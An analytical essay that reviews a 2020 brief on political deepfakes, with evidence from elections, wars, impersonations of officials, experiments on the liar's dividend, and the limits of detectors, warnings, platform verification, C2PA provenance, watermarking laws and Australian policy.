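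The attribution is fairly strong, though circumstantial. Darren Linvill of Clemson University found that accounts sharing the new videos had also shared earlier Storm-1516 material, according to the Associated Press story *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (MPR News, 2026). The digital forensics specialist Hany Farid thought AI had probably generated the Talarico video, but called the one about Brown "a fairly low-tech fake". X removed the original posts, though copies remained online.

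A second Russian network, Matryoshka, posted deepfakes of celebrities such as Robert De Niro and Cher telling people not to vote for Democrats. Bloomberg found the network's view counts were artificial. A clip could reach 200,000 views in its first hour and then get no more, with almost no likes or reposts. View counts on X are therefore poor evidence of how many people saw a post, and the 1.3 million for the Talarico post may be inflated too.

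The most visible users of political deepfakes in 2026 were American campaigns and their allies, who mostly bought advertising under their own names. The brief's section on propaganda is about states, troll farms and extremists, but its Belgian example was a better guide to what American parties would do.

### Whether the fakes changed votes

After the election, in which Republicans lost heavily and Talarico won, NPR concluded that AI-generated political ads had not swayed voters but would probably continue (Javaid, 2026). In the spring, strategists and experts had thought the ads were effective, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

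The result doesn't show who was right. Talarico might have won by more without the ads, or the ads might have helped him by angering his supporters. He was also running in a very good year for Democrats. Massie lost his primary, but Trump had endorsed his opponent and the race attracted $33 million in spending. To measure the ads' effect, researchers would need to show them to randomly chosen voters and compare those voters with others who had not seen them.

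*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind, though not one run during a campaign. In 2021, Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues showed more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults either a genuine political speech or a deepfake. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the people who had stormed the Capitol, and the Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigrants.

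Viewers found the deepfakes much less believable than the real speeches but still thought less of the politicians afterwards, especially if they had supported them before. Fact-checks made viewers doubt the videos more but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the damage faded within a week, and the deepfakes did not change viewers' broader political beliefs.

These findings fit the Austrian experiment with Ursula von der Leyen, in which a deepfake lowered viewers' opinions of her even though they distrusted it. They suggest that a single viewing in June would matter little in November. But campaigns can repeat an ad until election day, and among the Americans a second viewing did more damage. A small effect on a few late deciders could still matter in a close race, and the midterms provided no way to detect such an effect.

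### Deepfakes in wartime

On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers put a false surrender message on the website and news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24. A deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms spread on social media at the same time. Smith and Mansted had feared a similar combination of a hijacked news outlet and a forged video, but this attempt failed. The head did not match the body, officials had warned two weeks earlier that such a fake was likely, and Zelensky quickly posted a real video in reply. No unit is known to have surrendered because of the deepfake.

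In June 2023, hackers aired a similar fake through broadcasters in Russian regions near Ukraine. In it, Vladimir Putin appeared to announce an invasion and martial law. Russian officials denied it. The denials came quickly in both cases because the supposed speaker could answer for himself.

Journalists did worse during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. A deepfake showed a Pakistani army spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft. The investigative group Bellingcat found that it had almost 700,000 views on X before users attached a warning. Several large Indian news outlets, which had the skills to check it but were competing to publish first, reported it as true.

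Fakes reached a much larger audience during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. BBC Verify found that the three most popular fake videos had more than 100 million views between them across several platforms. Some clips exaggerated Iran's military strength or showed invented destruction in Israel. On 23 June, as Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, an account on X posted a fake video of an explosion at the gate, and news organisations repeated it. The fake was unusually hard to dismiss because the attack was real. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, traced the account to a covert network and concluded from the timing that its operators probably knew about the attack in advance.

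Fakes circulated again in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. There is no well-documented public case from any of these wars of a deepfake misleading a commander or changing a military decision. Armed forces would have good reasons to hide such a mistake, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that none occurred. Most of the fakes that outsiders can see were meant for the public, and the brief's concern about tampering with military data remains untested.

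### When the target is an official

In June 2025 an impostor used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. The impostor used a Signal account with the display name "Marco.Rubio@state.gov" to contact three foreign ministers, an American governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. The State Department thought the impostor was probably trying to gain access to information or accounts. An American official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

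That fits the expert-audience argument, since foreign ministers have staff who can phone the State Department. But voicemail also gave the targets time to check, so a live call is a harder test of the argument. In September 2024 Senator Ben Cardin, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, Ukraine's former foreign minister. Cardin became suspicious and ended the call after the caller asked politically loaded questions, including one about firing long-range missiles into Russia.

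The fake Kuleba's face and voice fooled Cardin at first, but he detected the deception because he knew what Kuleba was likely to say, as Smith and Mansted would have predicted. The Arup employee in Hong Kong also had doubts at first, but sent the money. Expertise seems to help most when an organisation requires people to check through a separate channel, and much less when one person is alone on a call with an apparent superior.

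Courts are better placed to detect fakes because they have time to examine evidence and the opposing side has a reason to look for flaws in it. In September 2025 a California judge, Victoria Kolakowski, dismissed a housing lawsuit after concluding that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfake videos as witness testimony. One supposed witness barely changed her expression and repeated the same movements. But the videos were crude, and nobody knows how many better ones have gone unnoticed.

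### The liar's dividend

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes* for the advantage that deepfakes give people who want to escape blame for something they really did. A politician caught on tape, for example, can say the tape is fake. Chesney and Citron added that this advantage grows as the public learns more about deepfakes, because the excuse becomes more plausible.

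Smith and Mansted used "liar's dividend" to mean the risk that debunking misinformation makes people trust all sources less, which can happen without a liar or anyone who benefits. They also described the tactic Chesney and Citron meant by the term, pointing to deepfake technology to cast doubt on a real recording, but didn't call it the liar's dividend. The two effects need separate evidence, because a guilty politician could use this tactic to keep some supporters without changing how much people trust the news.

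#### The Gabon video

The brief's example of a real recording that people dismissed as fake comes from Gabon. President Ali Bongo had a stroke in October 2018 and disappeared from public view. On 31 December the government released a video of his New Year address to counter rumours about his health. (The brief's text dates the video to 2019, but its caption has the right date.) Bongo's face looked stiff and he blinked little, and some opponents called the video a deepfake. On 7 January 2019, soldiers seized the national radio station and tried to start an uprising, which loyal forces put down within hours.

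Forensic analysts later found no evidence of manipulation, and a stroke could explain Bongo's appearance. Smith and Mansted wrote that the allegation "may have played a role" in provoking the coup attempt. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno went further in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), writing that it "helped to spur" the attempt.

The evidence for either statement is thin. In their broadcast, the soldiers said the address had reinforced doubts about Bongo's ability to do his job. That complaint makes sense if they thought the video was real and showed a sick man. Nobody has shown that the coup attempt depended on the deepfake rumour. The case is also not a liar's dividend in Chesney and Citron's sense, because Bongo's opponents made the false claim and he was not trying to escape blame for anything on the recording.

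#### Experiments on politicians who cry fake

Schiff and colleagues tested the liar's dividend in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Each participant learned about one of four real political scandals, 11,820 from a written report and 3,467 from a video. Some then read an invented response in which the politician called the story false or a deepfake. One version encouraged doubt about what anyone could believe, and the other blamed political opponents and appealed to supporters' loyalty. For comparison, others saw an apology, a simple denial or no response.

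When the scandal was reported in text, both versions of the lie increased support for the politician and worked better than silence or an apology. They were mostly ineffective against video, except in one experiment, where the appeal to loyalty helped discredit the recording. In another experiment, a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain.

These results support Chesney and Citron's idea as it applies to written reports, but they don't show that deepfakes cause the effect. Politicians were calling newspaper stories fake long before anyone could easily forge a video. The false claims were only "at least as effective" as a simple denial, so mentioning fakery may add little. Belief in the scandal did not consistently fall, which suggests that some people supported the politician without accepting the excuse.

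The experiments support the brief's version even less, because the false claims generally did not reduce trust in the media. But a short survey could easily miss a slow loss of trust over several years.

The finding about video may also be out of date. Schiff and colleagues finished their work before the public could generate convincing video from a written prompt, and viewers now have better reasons to doubt what they see. Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts feared voters would start to doubt real material. Viewers in the detection tests described earlier called many genuine clips fake, but the researchers had asked them to look for fakes.

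#### Real recordings called fake

Public figures have tried to dismiss real recordings as AI-generated. In August 2024 Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent a crowd at a Detroit airport, though many reporters had filmed the crowd. In September 2025 he said that a video of someone throwing a bag from a White House window was probably AI-generated, after his staff had indicated that it was real. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI.

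Tesla's lawyers made a similar argument in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. They declined to confirm that Elon Musk had made recorded statements about the safety of Tesla's Autopilot software, arguing that he was a frequent target of deepfakes. In 2023 the judge called this argument "deeply troubling" and tentatively ordered Musk to testify about the statements.

In June 2025 the San Francisco Chronicle published photographs of National Guard soldiers sleeping on bare floors in Los Angeles, where Trump had sent them during protests. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, shared the pictures, some X users called them fake or old. Others asked the chatbot Grok, which wrongly suggested that they came from Afghanistan in 2021. The Chronicle could vouch for the photographs, but people who relied on Grok to check them were given a false reason to disbelieve them.

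## Detection, public behaviour and proof of authenticity

Smith and Mansted wanted governments to fund research on detectors, software that estimates whether AI made or altered a piece of media, and to make platforms use them to label deepfakes. They didn't expect this to be enough, because in 2020 they already thought detectors were losing the "arms race" with sophisticated forgers and would mostly help people with the time and a reason to check, such as judges and officials. So they paired detection with their two other remedies, changes in online behaviour and proof of authenticity.

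### Why detectors fall behind

Developers build a detector by collecting media they know to be real or fake and training a neural network to score the fakes higher than the real items. They then choose a threshold, and the software flags anything that scores above it.

A detection network works out for itself which cues separate real videos from fake ones. In a face-swap video, it may use the seam where the new face meets the old head, or an incidental feature of the training data, such as a difference in how the developers compressed the real and fake files. A video generated from scratch has no such seam, and the incidental features vary between datasets. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of detectors' apparent progress to shortcuts of this kind.

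Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. They scored each by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip. Guessing gives 50%. One detector scored 94.3% on a collection of face swaps and similar fakes but 49.8% on clips from recent video generators. The best score on the recent clips was 69.7%.

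The researchers then retrained the best detector on clips from a single newer generator. The retrained detector scored at least 93.1% on three commercial generators it had never seen, but did no better than before on a fourth. When they retrained it on clips from a different generator instead, its average score fell. Fresh training data can therefore help a lot, but not reliably. Three of the detectors scored about 80% or more on the LTX 2.3 clips that human viewers could not distinguish from real footage.

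Social media platforms also make detection harder because they shrink uploads and destroy fine detail. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 232 political images and 173 political videos that had circulated online. The best academic or government detector had an AUROC of about 75% for images and 74% for videos. Paid tools generally did better than free ones. In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) found that ordinary JPEG compression could significantly reduce performance. Fewer than half of the detectors they tested scored above 60%.

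Some of the gap comes from poor tuning. On a collection of deepfakes shared in 2024, three open-source detectors were right 61% to 69% of the time, and the best commercial detector 82%. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, adjusted the training settings of one of the simple open-source methods and reached 81%. The Star's *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) reported that the tools it covered were better at recognising fake audio than fake video.

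### When most flags are wrong

Suppose a platform has a detector that is right 90% of the time, on fakes and real items alike, and that 1 post in 100 is fake. Out of 10,000 posts, 100 are fake and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 real posts. Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged posts, or about 8%, are fake. A platform that labelled every flagged post as fake would mostly be labelling real ones. Even if the detector were right 99% of the time, half of its flags would be wrong.

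By contrast, if half of the disputed videos a court examines are fake, 90% of the same detector's flags are correct. This supports the brief's view that detection suits courts better than social media, though Smith and Mansted based that view on time and incentives and did not mention base rates.

Members of the public are more likely to ask a chatbot than to buy a specialist detector. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, used AI tools to make false election material, including a picture of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box. Its researchers then asked chatbots whether the material was authentic. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most answered wrongly, even about images they had generated themselves. In a similar test, *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and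 Marchl, 2026) found that three leading chatbots failed to recognise videos from OpenAI's Sora as AI-generated in 78% to 95% of prompts when the videos had no visible watermark.

The Brennan Center repeated its test after a California law began requiring image generators to embed machine-readable labels. The chatbots still failed, and most of them didn't check for the labels, according to Ahmed's *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (2026). Google's Gemini was the exception. Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, said in an interview for Hendrix's *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026) that Gemini had started reading the labels and had improved. It had also become less confident when it found no label, which is the right response. The failure is therefore partly a product design problem, and companies could fix much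 of it without inventing a better detector.

### Warnings that spread doubt

Smith and Mansted believed people still took good-quality video at face value. They recommended public awareness campaigns that would use real examples and encourage people to consider where a video came from. Such a campaign succeeds if people get better at telling fake videos from real ones. If they only become more suspicious, they will reject real ones too.

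Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow's *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022) found that warning people about deepfakes also made them more suspicious of real video. In 2020 the researchers showed about 1,400 Americans either a real recording of an actor playing a politician or a deepfake of it. The politician wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before using conventional medicine. Half of each group also saw a warning that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said. On a seven-point scale, the warning raised suspicion of the deepfake by 0.5 points and of the real video by 0.73.

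A second experiment used a genuine clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. Among participants who saw the warning, 34.6% thought the clip was a deepfake, compared with 24.2% of those who did not. Those who saw the warning were also 14.1 percentage points less likely to say afterwards that Romney had ever supported access to abortion, so the warning left them less well informed about his record.

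The warning appeared directly above the video and gave no advice on how to check it, so it resembled an alarming headline more than the campaign in the brief. Teaching seems to work better. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), short lessons improved people's ability to tell real images from deepfakes by up to 13 percentage points without reducing their trust in the real ones. Advice about checking the source should stay useful longer than lessons about visible flaws, which will need updating as generators improve.

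*The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) describes experiments in which people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. The video influenced their judgement of the person's guilt even when they had read and believed a warning that it was fake.

### Whether debunking backfires

The brief also warns that debunking can backfire by spreading false content, making it seem legitimate or deepening distrust. Smith and Mansted cited Chesney and Citron's law article for this, although better evidence already existed. The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter had tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 Americans and found that none made people believe the false claim more. In 2021 they reported that fact-checks also reduced false beliefs in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain, and that most of the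 effects they retested more than two weeks later had lasted.

The brief was too pessimistic about how corrections affect their readers. Its concern that corrections could spread the fake is more reasonable, since a prominent fact-check can introduce it to people who would never have seen it. Some damage can also remain after a correction, as the American and Dutch deepfake experiments showed.

### Verified accounts

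Smith and Mansted wanted platforms to verify more accounts, with "stringent checks", so that users could tell who was speaking. Twitter did almost the opposite in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. Its blue tick had meant that staff had confirmed the identity of a prominent person or organisation, but Twitter began selling it for $8 a month without properly checking who the buyers were. Within days, an account with a tick posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free, and the real company had to apologise.

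Twitter paused the scheme and brought it back with some safeguards, but one of the accounts that shared the fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023 also had a paid tick. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the company, by then called X, €120 million for several breaches of EU law, including misleading users with the tick. Selling a badge that people associate with identity checks can be worse than having no badge, because people may trust accounts that nobody has checked.

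None of this is evidence against strict verification, which X stopped using for most accounts. But strict verification would not have prevented the 2013 hijacking of the Associated Press's account.

### Silence before a vote

In the brief, a "firebreak" is a rule that slows or stops content at a sensitive time, when there is too little time to check it. The brief's example is a media blackout in the hours before an election. Slovakia had such a rule in 2023, a 48-hour silence before its parliamentary election. As the silence began on 28 September, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss buying votes. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation.

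The silence restricted what broadcasters and politicians could say in response, but people on Facebook and Telegram could keep sharing the recording. Šimečka's party came second, and whether or not the fake affected that result, the case reveals a serious flaw in the proposal. A blackout can help a forger if it restricts the organisations best able to correct a lie but not the people spreading it.

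Smith and Mansted did not mention that Australia already had a rule with a similar gap. Television and radio stations may not carry election advertising from the end of the Wednesday before a Saturday vote, but the ban does not cover online advertising.

A narrower option is to ban the fakes and let the debate continue. Since January 2024, South Korea has prohibited realistic AI-generated campaign material in the 90 days before an election, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison. Its election commission found almost 400 violations before the parliamentary vote that April. The count shows that officials were enforcing the law, but not how many fakes the law deterred or officials missed.

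American courts are less likely to accept such a ban. California passed one in 2024 that covered deceptive election content from 120 days before a vote, and a federal judge struck it down the next year on free speech grounds. More than two dozen states have laws on election deepfakes, but most only require disclosure, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026).

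### How a file can carry its history

The brief's third remedy is for institutions to mark what is genuine instead of trying to find every fake. Smith and Mansted compared this with the response to the photocopier, which made forgery easier until officials began certifying copies. The leading attempt to do this for digital media is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. The idea predated the brief, as Adobe, the New York Times and Twitter had announced a related project in November 2019.

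C2PA's standard defines provenance data, a signed record of where a file came from and how people edited it. For a press photograph, it works like this:

1. The camera saves the picture and records facts about it, such as the time and the model of camera.
2. It runs the picture's data through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one pixel produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly make another picture with the same one.
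3. The camera signs the hash and the recorded facts with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold. It stores the signed record in the file with a certificate that identifies the signer.
4. If a picture editor crops the photograph in compatible software, the program records the crop, hashes the new version and signs a second record that refers back to the original one.
5. A reader's software calculates the hash again and compares it with the signed one. It then uses the signer's public key, a matching number that anyone may have, to check the signature, and consults a list of trusted certificate issuers.

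If someone alters the picture without signing a new record, the hashes no longer match. A forger can't hide the change by replacing the hash, because that would invalidate the signature.

A valid signature doesn't prove that a picture shows what its caption claims. Someone could point a C2PA camera at a screen showing a deepfake and get a validly signed photograph. Cameras can also have faults. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a photographer found a way to make the Z6III camera sign an image that had not come from a C2PA capture.

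The more common problem is that the record disappears. When someone uploads a photograph, the platform usually makes a smaller copy and may discard the attached data. A screenshot creates a new file without that data. Most genuine pictures also lack provenance data, so a viewer can infer almost nothing from its absence.

### Watermarks and blockchains

A watermark is a signal in the content itself, so it is more likely than a signed record to survive an upload. Google's SynthID, for example, slightly changes the pixels of a generated image in ways that people can't see but Google's software can recognise. Watermarks usually carry less information than a signed record, and they can't help verify a real photograph unless its publisher adds one. Determined users can often damage or remove them, and people who run a downloadable model on their own computers can often leave them out.

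Another weakness, Norden pointed out, is that even when every company marks its output, one company's tool may not be able to read another's marks. C2PA's standard is meant to solve this for signed records. It also allows a watermark to point to a stored copy of a record if a platform has removed the original.

Smith and Mansted suggested using blockchain, a shared ledger that participants can add to but can't easily rewrite. A news agency could publish a photograph's hash there on the day it was taken, so that anyone could later confirm the file had existed by then. But the ledger can't show whether the photograph was genuine, and a copy that a platform has compressed will have a different hash. Fox Corporation launched a blockchain system for its journalism in 2024. C2PA doesn't need a blockchain, because an ordinary digital signature already reveals tampering, and the main difficulty is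 keeping the record attached to the picture.

### Whether platforms show the labels

In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with C2PA data to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few would see it. In a larger audit that autumn, the news site Indicator published 516 AI-generated posts on several platforms and found that only about 30% were correctly labelled. Most of the companies had publicly promised to label such content, so the voluntary approach was failing even when files carried the data needed to identify them.

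Governments have since made more of this compulsory. Chinese rules in force since September 2025 require generators to attach visible and hidden labels and platforms to check for them. This is close to what the brief wanted platforms to do, though China already censors the internet heavily. European Union rules that began to apply in August 2026 require companies to make AI-generated content detectable and people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. Existing products had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the first requirement.

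California's AI Transparency Act, which also took effect on 2 August 2026, required large generative AI companies to label their output and provide a free detection tool. Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025) explains that an amendment had delayed the act until that date and added duties for large platforms and camera makers. Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS checked 13 companies that month. In *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, Indicator reported that seven appeared to have no dedicated public tool. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised all the test images from its own generator.

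That is much easier than general detection, because each company knows what mark it put in its images. California quickly broadened the law. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the state extended it on 30 September to every publicly accessible generator, whereas the original version covered only those with more than a million monthly users. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* reported that neither chamber of Congress had considered a bill on AI-generated images outside the context of sexual abuse.

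Labelling rules also carry the risk that people who get used to seeing labels will assume unlabelled content is genuine. Lin and colleagues warn about this because many misleading political images are cheap fakes, which an AI label would not cover. Criminals and foreign intelligence services have no reason to comply with the rules.

### Australia

Some Australian measures since 2020 resemble the brief's recommendations, but that is not evidence that Smith and Mansted influenced them. In December 2019, before the brief appeared, the government had already asked platforms to write a voluntary code on disinformation, which the industry published in February 2021.

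A bill introduced in September 2024 would have gone further by letting the communications regulator demand information from platforms, enforce industry codes and set its own standards if those failed, with fines of up to 5% of global turnover. Critics said platforms would remove lawful opinions to avoid the fines. The bill passed the House of Representatives, but the government abandoned it that November because it could not get a majority in the Senate.

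Parliament did agree on sexual deepfakes. The Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024 made it a crime to share sexual material depicting an adult without consent, whether or not the material is real. The maximum sentence is six years, or seven if the offender also created or altered the material. Making a deepfake without sharing it is not an offence under the act. Regulators can also use civil law. In September 2025 the Federal Court fined Anthony Rotondo A$343,500 for posting deepfake pornography of prominent Australian women.

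Australia has relied on advice to promote proof of authenticity. In January 2025, its cyber security agency and its American, British and Canadian counterparts recommended C2PA provenance data and urged organisations to combine it with watermarks so that it would survive an upload. Later that year, the National AI Centre published voluntary guidance for businesses on labelling AI-generated content. Neither document requires platforms to preserve provenance data or show it to users.

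The widest gap is in election law. Federal law requires political advertisements to identify who authorised them and prohibits misleading people about how to cast a vote, but at the May 2025 election it did not generally prohibit lies about a candidate. A year earlier, Tom Rogers, then the electoral commissioner, had told senators that his agency could not stop a deepfake of a politician if it carried a proper authorisation. The government introduced a bill on truth in political advertising in November 2024, but it lapsed before the election. South Australia and the Australian Capital Territory have laws against inaccurate political advertising, but only for their own elections.
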